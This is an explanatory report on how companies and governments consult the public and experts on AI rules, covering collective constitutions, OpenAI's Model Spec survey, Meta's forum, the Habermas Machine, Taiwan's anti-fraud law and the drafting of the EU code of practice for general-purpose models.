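The public voted only in the second step, and the researchers' choices in the other steps also shaped the constitution. In the third step, for example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. AI agents can now send emails and fill in forms, so anyone repeating the exercise could not remove the proposal for that reason and would have to decide whether the public should have a say on it.

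### How the counting rule changes the result

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that a collective constitution involves a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. Huang and colleagues had tried to limit this problem in the way they counted votes. Their software sorted participants into groups that tended to vote alike, and found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. It then gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus". With two groups, A and B, the score is:

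score = (share of A that agrees) × (share of B that agrees)

The table applies this rule to three invented statements. Group A has 700 people and group B has 300.

| Statement | A agrees | B agrees | All 1,000 agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot should admit when it is unsure | 90% | 85% | 88.5% | 0.77 |
| The chatbot should refuse to tell offensive jokes | 95% | 25% | 74% | 0.24 |
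| The chatbot should name its sources | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

All three statements have majority support. If the constitution has room for two, a simple count picks the first and the statement about jokes, which three-quarters of group B reject. Group-aware consensus picks the first and the statement about sources, because the product falls sharply when either group is opposed, however large the other group is.

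In the actual experiment, the lowest score among the included statements was 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each, and one that everyone in one group supported still needed 72.3% in the other. Of the three invented statements, only the first would have passed. An organiser can't simply reuse that threshold elsewhere, because the score shrinks as the number of groups grows. With four groups, 85% support in each gives a score of only 0.52.

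The rule protects groups that vote differently across many statements, but it does less for a small minority with one strong objection. Suppose blind people make up 2% of each opinion group and all of them oppose a statement that everyone else supports. The statement scores 0.96 and passes easily. An organiser who wants to catch that objection has to consult blind people separately.

### What the public's model did differently

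About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

The model with the public's constitution was about as capable as the one with Anthropic's. It scored 72.3% against 72.4% on a broad test of knowledge and language, and 85.6% against 85.2% on school mathematics. It showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. They found a barely significant difference on a second scale, but Huang and colleagues label it inconsistently, so it is unclear which model the raters preferred on that scale.

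When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists accept that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public's model declined more often to answer questions about political opinions, and its answers matched Americans' views less well across the political spectrum, by two to three percentage points. Its constitution came from a representative sample of Americans, but they had asked for impartiality and had not asked the model to share their opinions.

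These differences fit the two constitutions, but they don't show that the model follows any one principle. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of that, and *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated it. Participants also voted on each principle separately, so they never said what the model should do when being helpful conflicts with being impartial, and the researchers left such trade-offs to the model.

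### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI compared its model specification, the Model Spec, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Spec. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

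The 80% measures agreement with a model's reading of the Spec, and the Spec leaves a lot open to interpretation. OpenAI acknowledged that it had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how the model read the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training and not from the Spec.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went through OpenAI's internal review. One change OpenAI adopted clarified an existing rule, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content". The new wording allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whichever politician or party it concerns, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group.

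OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals. Many participants wanted the models to write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its intentions but needed more research and safeguards first.

The participants never saw the proposed changes, so nobody knows whether they would have thought the changes reflected their views. Someone who preferred a bold answer about one politician may not have wanted a general rule that permits such answers.

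OpenAI returned to the same data in January 2026 with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which published about 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers to 986 prompts. Some of the criteria came from the researchers, and participants wrote the others. They show why people preferred an answer and where they disagree. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context.

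The researchers also made a shorter version that keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt. It is easier to use, but they warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. It therefore loses much of the disagreement that made the longer version informative.

To check the criteria, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. They therefore predict this crowd's average preferences fairly well, but any one person's only weakly.

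### Meta's Community Forum

Participants in both of these studies gave their views without discussing them. In October 2023, Meta funded a weekend of online discussion about how chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the design, which Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab directed.

The forum had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They considered 38 proposals on questions such as whether a chatbot should reveal that it is a bot, use people's online activity to personalise its answers, or serve as a romantic partner. An advisory committee checked the briefing materials, which gave arguments for and against each proposal. Participants met in small groups on a video platform, where an automated moderator managed the queue of speakers and prompted quiet members to talk.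 Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts. Participants answered the same survey before and after, as did a control group of 1,108 people who took no part in the discussions.

In all four countries the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose.

| Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

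Although Meta sells AI products, the forum was probably not just promotion, because participants became more aware of a fault in chatbots. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. The share of Americans who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot also rose, from 59.5% to 71.3%, which suggests that some participants tried one because of the event.

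It is harder to know whom the participants represent. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. It invited 3,974 of these, and 1,545 attended, or 9.4% of those interviewed. The organisers weighted the answers so that the sample matched each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education. Chang and colleagues conclude that the results apply to the general population, but weighting can't correct for an interest in AI that led people to spend a weekend discussing it. Before the discussions, nearly half of the American participants saw AI's impact as positive, compared with 17% in Pew's poll. Pew asked about the next 20 years, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to raise doubts about whether the participants were representative.

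The control group doesn't remove this problem, because it came from the same pool of interested people. It does help show whether opinions would have changed without the forum, but the comparison is imperfect because 74% of the control group finished the study and only 39% of those invited to the forum did.

Broxmeyer (2024) explained in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that Meta published the results so other companies, researchers and governments could use them. Meta held another forum in October 2024, on AI agents that act on a user's behalf, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025).

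### The Habermas Machine

A forum of this kind ends with a table of percentages, and someone still has to write a text that participants can accept. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether a language model could write such a text and described their "Habermas Machine" in *Science* in 2024. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who held that political decisions gain legitimacy from open and reasoned argument among equals.

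1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question of public policy.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts several statements that the group might share.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, and shows the group the drafts that do best.
4. Members rank these drafts and write criticisms of the leading one.
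5. The language model uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the members choose among them.

More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. In the comparison with human mediators, a person read the same opinions and wrote a rival statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, and rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members often held more similar views afterwards. The researchers found that the revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms and did not just repeat the majority's opinion. They obtained similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

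A 56% preference is a modest lead, and the human mediators were ordinary participants who were paid for writing well. A professional mediator might have beaten the machine. Unlike a professional, though, the machine could serve hundreds of groups at once.

Critics object that participants send their opinions to a model and get a text back without ever talking to one another, so nobody has to answer a stranger's question or hear how a rule would affect that person's life. Habermas cared about the exchange of reasons, and a model that predicts well which wording people will accept may find agreement without that exchange. The system also doesn't check facts, so a group that shares a mistake can end up with a well-written statement of it. Agreements about AI also raise a conflict of interest, because an AI company's model would be drafting the public's position on AI companies. A convener could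 reduce that risk by using models from several developers and publishing every draft.

### Taiwan's assembly and its anti-fraud law

The companies in these experiments asked the public about their own products. A government can also consult the public about companies, and it can turn the result into law. On 23 March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry worked with the same Stanford lab to hold an online assembly on how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", which roughly means whether people can trust what they see online.

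*「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports that the assembly's organisers sent 200,000 text messages at random and received 1,760 usable replies. They selected a group that matched the population by gender, age and place of residence, and 447 people attended. Participants met in 44 groups, 12 of them made up of people with digital jobs.

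One topic was whether platforms should regulate themselves more strictly or the government should supervise them more closely. Participants wanted both. About 85% supported stronger self-regulation, according to Participedia, a database of public participation. A Japanese-language page, *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*, quotes the ministry's results, in which 85.5% supported substantial fines for large platforms that harm information integrity by misusing AI, down 4.4 points from before the discussion. Support for giving platforms the main responsibility also fell 3.2 points, to 85.3%. Most participants therefore held these views before the discussion, which slightly weakened their support.

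They also asked whether fines would be larger than the profits from breaking the rules, a problem that California's $1 million maximum also raises. In April, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs presented the assembly's views to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the transcript in its *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*.

The cabinet approved a package of anti-fraud measures on 9 May, 47 days after the assembly (Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024) covered the decision). The resulting law took effect on 31 July. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a law firm's guide, sets out what it demands of Google, Meta, TikTok and LINE, a messaging company:

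- They must verify who places and who pays for an advertisement, and display this information.
- They must make sure that an advertisement discloses any use of AI to imitate a person.
- They must remove or block a suspected scam within 24 hours of a notice from the authorities. If they don't, they may have to compensate victims jointly with the advertiser.
- They face fines of up to 10 million Taiwan dollars (about US$345,000), and the government can restrict access to a platform that commits serious violations.

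The ministry used these powers in May 2025 to fine Meta 1 million Taiwan dollars over two advertisements. Within weeks, it fined Meta another 15 million for 23 cases, according to TRT World's *Taiwan fines Meta with over $512,000 for lacking advertiser transparency* (2025).

Audrey Tang, digital minister at the time of the assembly, describes it as the source of the law. In Tang's account, more than 85% of participants were happy with a bundle of policies, the rest could live with it, and "so, it became law". Tang adds that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% during 2025, according to official sources.

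The assembly's influence is hard to separate from other causes. Almost a year before it met, Taipei Times (2023) reported a call for the digital ministry to make platforms remove scam advertisements within a set period. In *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly*, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs promised only that citizens' views would provide "important references" for its policies. The assembly probably did not invent the policy, but it may have helped the government move quickly, because ministers could tell the platforms that a cross-section of citizens had heard the arguments and still wanted fines.

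The law was also only part of a larger campaign. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, from the American defence institute DKI APCSS, credits a wider anti-fraud initiative with halving losses from online scams in its first 12 months. That initiative included AI tools for detecting suspicious bank accounts and a website where the public could report scam advertisements. Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure how many got through.

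### What companies usually do

Most companies that build AI do nothing like this. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares what official guidance recommends with what developers do. It draws on 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, a survey of 130 people who work on AI and interviews with ten of them.

Twenty-six of the 29 organisations recommended involving outsiders in order to share decision-making power more evenly. Only 11% of the survey respondents gave a similar reason. Far more wanted to understand people's needs (58%) or make a product easier to use (48%).

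| Group | System affects this group | Developers involved this group |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 28% | 4% |
| People affected who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |

About 36 of the 130 respondents (28%) worked on systems that affect the public, and about five (4%) involved the public. Even if all five were among those 36, roughly six out of seven projects that affect the public left it out. Kallina and colleagues found no sign that developers were more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it.

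Timing also limits outsiders' influence. Companies mostly brought them in after a product's purpose was settled, to test a prototype or how easy the product was to use. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives with the people it would affect. Eight said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with their employer's commercial interests. One had reported serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that managers worried mainly about bad press.

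The study is limited because most respondents came from a paid research panel and the sample was largely male and British. The sample's bias probably makes companies look better than they are, though, because the recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement and may have attracted people who care about it.

The Partnership on AI has tried to narrow the gap with advice for companies that are new to public engagement. Its *Guidance for Inclusive AI* lists higher profits and a better reputation among the reasons to consult people. It also helps companies think about whom to ask. Employees with disabilities, for example, are easy to reach and may know the people who make the decisions. But they may hold back criticism for fear of losing their jobs, and their lives may differ from those of disabled people with less money or education.

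According to the guidance, the company that sponsors an engagement can end it at any time and keeps control of the information collected. Participants can choose whether to take part, but they may have little or no control over how the company uses their answers.

### Consulting without giving up a decision

That description supports the common charge that companies consult the public to look democratic and then do as they like. In its survey, OpenAI chose the prompts, generated the answers, inferred the proposals and decided which to accept, though its *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that public feedback helps "keep humanity in control" of AI. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also notes that final authority stays with the provider. Meta chose the four countries for its forum. One of its representatives told Democracy Technologies that the company was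 still working out how best to bring such input into its systems, but that "the commitment is very real".

Companies have serious arguments against being bound by public input. Participants in OpenAI's survey ranked one answer at a time, and a single political message tailored to one reader looks harmless. The survey did not ask them to consider the danger of millions of such messages. A thousand paid participants also have no mandate from the rest of the public, whereas the company will answer in court if a model harms someone. Consultation can still matter without being binding. The public's constitution changed how Anthropic's experimental model behaved, and OpenAI published its data and its reasons for refusing two popular proposals, so outsiders can dispute them.

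This reply justifies a veto over dangerous proposals, but most of the questions in these studies were not dangerous. One was whether a chatbot should take a side or set out the arguments when someone asks about universal basic income. A company could promise to adopt whatever wins broad support on questions like that. An independent organisation could run the vote and hold the data, so that the company could not cancel it if it was going badly.

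A company could take its objections to dangerous proposals back to the participants. OpenAI could have explained the risk of mass political targeting and asked whether people still wanted tailored messages. It was able to reach them, since 685 of the original participants came back for the follow-up study that Hitzig and colleagues describe. If most had changed their minds, the refusal would have had public support. Otherwise, OpenAI could still have refused, but it could no longer have suggested that participants had overlooked the risk.

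Decisions that cost the sponsor money are harder. Meta's forum discussed whether chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise conversations, which can be valuable to a company that depends on advertising. If participants rejected the practice and Meta alone complied, it would bear a cost that its competitors avoided, and a better-designed forum would not change that. Kallina and colleagues therefore recommend legal incentives to involve affected people from the start of a project, including an impact assessment in which a company reports how it worked out a system's purpose with them. Its competitors would then have the same duty.

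## Drafting a detailed text and settling objections

After a convener has gathered the views of experts and the public, someone has to turn those views into sentences that a company can follow and an inspector can check. The European Union did this between September 2024 and July 2025 for its code of practice on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The three drafts and many of the objections to them are public, so outsiders can compare what each side asked for with what it got.

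### The legal duty behind the code

The EU's AI Act places two sets of duties on developers of general-purpose models ("providers" in the Act). Article 53 requires every developer to document its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Under Article 55, developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model is classified as having systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, though its developer can contest the classification.

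The Act gives little detail about these duties. Article 55, for example, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" without saying what counts as adequate. EU product laws normally leave such details to technical standards. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, explains that standards would have taken too long, because the duties applied a year after the Act came into force and few companies had settled practices to standardise. Article 56 therefore made the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, responsible for organising a code to be used until European standards are ready.

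If the participants had failed to finish a code by 2 August 2025, the AI Office could have set the rules itself, according to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. A company that stalled the talks therefore risked getting rules it had no part in writing. The Partnership on AI has never had a fallback like this, so if its members can't agree, nothing changes, which suits anyone who prefers the status quo.

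Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) promises signatories simpler compliance and more predictable enforcement, because the Commission will focus on whether they follow the code. But following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a signatory can still be in breach of it.

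### Who held the pen

The AI Office first planned to draft the code in private but opened the process after public and political pressure, according to CSIS. It invited participants in July 2024 and ran a consultation that drew 427 submissions. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that nearly 1,000 participants joined the online opening meeting on 30 September. More than two-thirds were academics or individual experts. Industry made up 21% and the developers of general-purpose models 4%, or about 40 participants.

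The AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to write the text, among them Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. It chose them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests in the matter. They led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk, which covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. Participants spoke at meetings, answered polls and sent written comments, but they did not vote on the text, and the chairs decided what to change.

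When independent drafters write the text, a company gains little by filling a meeting with its own staff, and a small group with a good argument has a chance of being heard. The 4% therefore matters less than it seems to. But the AI Office picked the drafters, gave them legal advice and would later enforce the result. An enforcer wants a text it can apply but also wants companies to sign, and those aims can conflict.

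Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October 2024, before the first draft appeared. The Commission explained that the code was mainly addressed to them. CSIS predicted that the "true, unfiltered interactions" would take place in these workshops and that the other groups might matter less as a result. To limit this problem, the AI Office said it would share the minutes with all participants, according to European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs did not plan additional workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models until March 2025, when they published the third draft, according to European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

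### Three drafts in four months

| Draft | Published | Comments due | Time to comment | Time from deadline to next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 days | 21 days |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days | 55 days |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 days | More than three months |

Participants sent 354 written submissions on the first draft, so the 13 chairs had to deal with about 17 a day to publish the second on time. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs warned that where a passage had not changed, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". A participant whose objection had no effect therefore couldn't tell whether the chairs had rejected it or not yet considered it. Under Resnick's test for rough consensus, the objection would count as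 answered only if they had rejected it.

The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology policy site that argued the industry's case, called the process rushed in *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*. It complained that participants had only 10 days, counting working days, for the first draft and would have to study the second over the Christmas holidays. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some civil society groups also found the speed and the technical detail a barrier. Both complaints are fair, but short deadlines hurt a small charity more than a company with a legal department in Brussels.

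The deadlines also affected each side's bargaining power. The duties would apply from 2 August 2025 whether or not a code existed. The Act asked for a final text by 2 May, three months earlier, but the text came out in July, leaving companies only a few weeks to prepare. A company that wanted a clear route to compliance had reason to accept a text it disliked. But the Commission wanted signatures before August, so a large developer's threat to refuse became stronger as the date approached.

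That July, the heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act and the code. The EU later postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*), but the rules for general-purpose models went ahead.

### External evaluation, draft by draft

In the 2023 survey of experts, almost everyone supported third-party audits without saying when a company should need one. The chairs had to decide.

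| Version | External assessment before release |
|---|---|
| First draft | "Sufficient independent expert testing", for example by the AI Office or other outside evaluators |
| Second draft | Only for risks where the developer can't show that its model adds nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market, or lacks the expertise to assess the risk itself |
| Third draft | Required unless the model "can be deemed sufficiently safe" |
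| Final text | Required for some models |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) included open questions, such as who would count as a suitable evaluator and when outside testing might be unnecessary. Developers replied that there were too few qualified evaluators and that the testing rule could become a system of official approval before release. Others insisted on compulsory testing. In the second draft, the chairs reported both positions in a box beside the revised measure and explained how they had tried to accommodate them.

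They narrowed the duty to the two situations in the table. A developer that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could do the assessment itself and explain why. The results would be due only when the developer released the model. A developer that disagreed with the assessors could record its disagreement and release the model anyway, so outside assessors could embarrass a company but could not block a release.

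These boxes are probably the most useful part of the procedure for other conveners to copy. They show which groups asked for a change and why the drafters made it, so a group that opposed the change can dispute the reasoning. But they don't name the organisations, and "providers, in particular, voiced concerns" could mean three developers or thirty.

In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs made external assessment the default again, with an exception for sufficiently safe models. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) nevertheless described the draft as narrowing third-party evaluation. How strict the rule is depends on how easily a company's model can qualify for the exception.

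Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* reports that industry bodies still considered external assessment burdensome. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the chairs to make external assessment optional, arguing that Recital 114, in the Act's introduction, lets developers choose between internal and external testing. The chairs had relied on the same recital to justify their conditions. The Disruptive Competition Project added that EU legislators had already rejected compulsory third-party assessment while negotiating the Act.

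If that account is right, the objection is serious, because appointed experts shouldn't revive a rule that elected legislators rejected. The chairs could answer that nobody has to sign the code, but a company that doesn't sign still has to explain to the AI Office how its own measures compare with the code's, which weakens that answer.

Industry was also divided. CSIS notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei supported mandatory third-party testing. The shortage of evaluators was real, but it existed partly because evaluation was not required, since few people will set up a testing firm without customers.

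The final text kept the requirement for some models. The Partnership on AI, which had contributed to all four working groups, welcomed this in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. It also asked for more detailed guidance in future versions, including stronger legal protection for outside evaluators.

### The indicators that disappeared

The second draft used "key performance indicators" to turn the commitments into figures that an inspector could check. One gave outside researchers access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. Another let them publish their findings after giving the developer 60 days' notice. The chairs reported that few people had objected to the principle of testing after release.

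In the third draft, the drafters removed every indicator and told participants not to expect any in the final version. They said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. CSIS had argued earlier that the Act itself did not set such internal timelines, and that the timelines should help companies adapt, not become requirements that could lead to fines.

Removing the indicators made the code easier to keep up to date and gave companies more freedom in how they achieved results, but it also made some promises much harder to check. If a researcher waits 45 days for access, a company has clearly missed a 30-day limit, but under a promise to "facilitate" independent assessment, it can still argue that it complied. Drafters worried about rigid numbers could keep them as defaults and let a company depart from one if it publishes a reason.

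CSIS noted that the second draft replaced "signatories will" with "signatories commit to" in most measures, to stress that the code was voluntary. The final safety chapter uses "commit to" for its headline commitments and "will" for the detailed measures beneath them.

### Which risks count as systemic

The first draft listed six risks that signatories would have to treat as systemic:

- offensive cyber capabilities
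- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over autonomous models
- the use of models to automate AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale illegal discrimination

Companies could choose to add other risks, such as large-scale invasions of privacy. By the third draft, discrimination was no longer on the compulsory list, and privacy had not been added. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights. The Act's introduction gives discrimination and loss of privacy as examples.

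The chairs read the definition differently. In their statement on the final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that the definition's core is risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. On this reading, discrimination is a serious harm but belongs under other rules, because a small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as badly as a frontier model can.

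Industry used much the same argument against manipulation, a risk that was still on the list. In the submission in the German register, it asked to move manipulation to a section that companies would only be encouraged to consider, arguing that manipulation depends mostly on how a company builds a model into a product. Anyone who removes discrimination from the list because weak models can cause it has to explain why manipulation should stay. A good explanation would be that more capable models are more persuasive, which researchers can test.

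Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, also objected. In its comments, *EU AI Act*, it repeated concerns about the selected risks that it had raised on the first draft. But it welcomed the plan for regular updates, which would let companies concentrate on more immediate dangers instead of predicting technology years ahead.

The Partnership on AI wrote that the final text covered a wider range of risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and credited the chairs with listening. So civil society recovered some of what it had lost in the third draft. But the text can include a risk without making clear how thoroughly a company must assess it, and the Partnership still wanted more guidance on identifying systemic risks.

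### Copyright

EU law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved the rights. The Act requires developers to respect such reservations, and the code had to set out how. Under the first draft, developers would use only crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages that a website's owner wants automated programs to leave alone. They would also publish the names of their crawlers, take reasonable steps to avoid piracy sites, and tell the AI Office, on request, where their training data came from and what permissions they had.

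Rightsholders' organisations wanted as much disclosure as possible, since an author who doesn't know that a company used her book can't enforce her rights. The second draft moved towards their position by asking companies to document how they had acquired the rights to their data. The Disruptive Competition Project wanted the chairs to delete everything that went beyond existing copyright law, arguing that a code for complying with the AI Act should not extend another law.

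The third draft kept the core measures but simplified them. ActuIA's *Code of Good Practices for General-Purpose AI* found the tone "less incisive" and pointed to a new clause that let companies refuse to act on complaints that were "manifestly unfounded or excessive". COMMUNIA also criticized how the draft handled copyright transparency, in *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. COMMUNIA campaigns for the public domain and does not represent rightsholders, so rightsholders were not the only ones demanding disclosure.

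The AI Office settled part of this dispute outside the code. While the code was being drafted, the Office itself wrote the template for the public summary of training content, although CSIS had argued that participants should decide how much detail the template required. An illustrator can therefore look up the name of a company's crawler to block it, but the more detailed records of what the company has already copied go to the AI Office in confidence.

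### Who saw the last version

The longest gap in the timetable came after the third draft, when the chairs stopped publishing drafts for comment. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025), Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, and Oueslati works on AI governance at The Future Society, a non-profit.

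They argued that the Commission was judging the code's success by whether big companies signed it, which let the companies demand weaker wording in return for signing. They thought the Commission had more power than it was using, because it could approve the code without any signatures and give it general validity across the EU. That would make the code the official way of assessing compliance.

CSIS had argued the opposite in January, writing that civil society and independent experts far outnumbered industry and that a code produced "against" industry would have no legitimacy. Developers also know which measures they can carry out. That is a good reason to consult them closely, as the workshops did, but it doesn't explain why they should see a text that the other participants could not.

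In their final statement, the chairs said that several rounds of feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts had shaped the safety chapter, and that writing it had required "difficult trade-offs" and dealing with legal constraints. They did not list the trade-offs. Chatham House suggested that the AI Office and the chairs publish a report on how the process worked, covering which meetings should be open and how to handle lobbying by very powerful companies. A simpler precaution would be to send the near-final text to every participant on the same day and publish every change they then request.

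Companies also had a reasonable complaint about confidentiality. The third draft's documentation form called for the amount of training data to two significant figures, and the industry submission proposed ranges instead. A company with 1,234 million items would report 1.2 billion on the form, whereas a range might show only that it had between 1 and 10 billion. The submission also proposed leaving out how companies generate artificial training data and how their models depart from standard designs, because a rival could use such details.

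The chairs protected the information mainly by limiting who receives it. Much of it goes to the AI Office only on request, and the final safety chapter says the office must handle what it receives under the Act's confidentiality rules. This addresses the fear that rivals will see the information better than the fear that it will leak. It also means the public has to rely on the AI Office to notice a problem.

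### Who signed and who refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, as did the European developers Aleph Alpha and Mistral AI, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Google signed despite warning that the code risked slowing AI in Europe. The major Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek did not sign.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code went too far and would "throttle" the development and release of frontier models in Europe, according to Chatham House. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that Meta had announced its refusal in February 2025, before the third draft. Its objection can't have depended on the final wording, so further concessions might not have changed its decision.

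The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and a company can sign them separately. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions were an over-reach. xAI might not have signed at all if it had been required to accept every chapter. But separate chapters also let a company take credit for signing while avoiding the chapter it would find most burdensome, so a published list of signatories should show which chapters each one accepted.

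### What a company faces if it doesn't sign

Meta and xAI still have to obey the whole Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that has not signed the code should show how its own measures meet the legal duties, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in the code. The developer may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works.

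The code therefore influences even companies that reject it, because they can use a different method but have to explain how it differs. This puts less pressure on them than a fine would, and it leaves room for a company that has found a better method. But some of the work of explaining is the same whatever the company's size, so a small developer that shares Meta's objections may sign because it lacks the resources to refuse.

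Nemitz and Oueslati also predict that failing to follow the code could hurt a company in American courts, where a judge might treat the failure as a lack of reasonable care. The company could reply that it followed another recognised method.

A convener without legal backing could copy the independent drafters, the published drafts and the explanations of changes. It would need a substitute for the gap analysis, which a group of large buyers could provide by asking every supplier that hasn't adopted a practice to explain in writing what it does instead.

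### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. Even if the Commission caught only one breach in ten, the average penalty per breach could reach €60 million, far more than California's $1 million.

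The Commission needs enough staff to use these powers. In July 2025 the chairs called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 across the teams that implement the Act. A year later, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating models had 36 people. The chairs wrote the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. If the threshold doesn't change, a small staff will have to supervise companies the chapter was not meant for.

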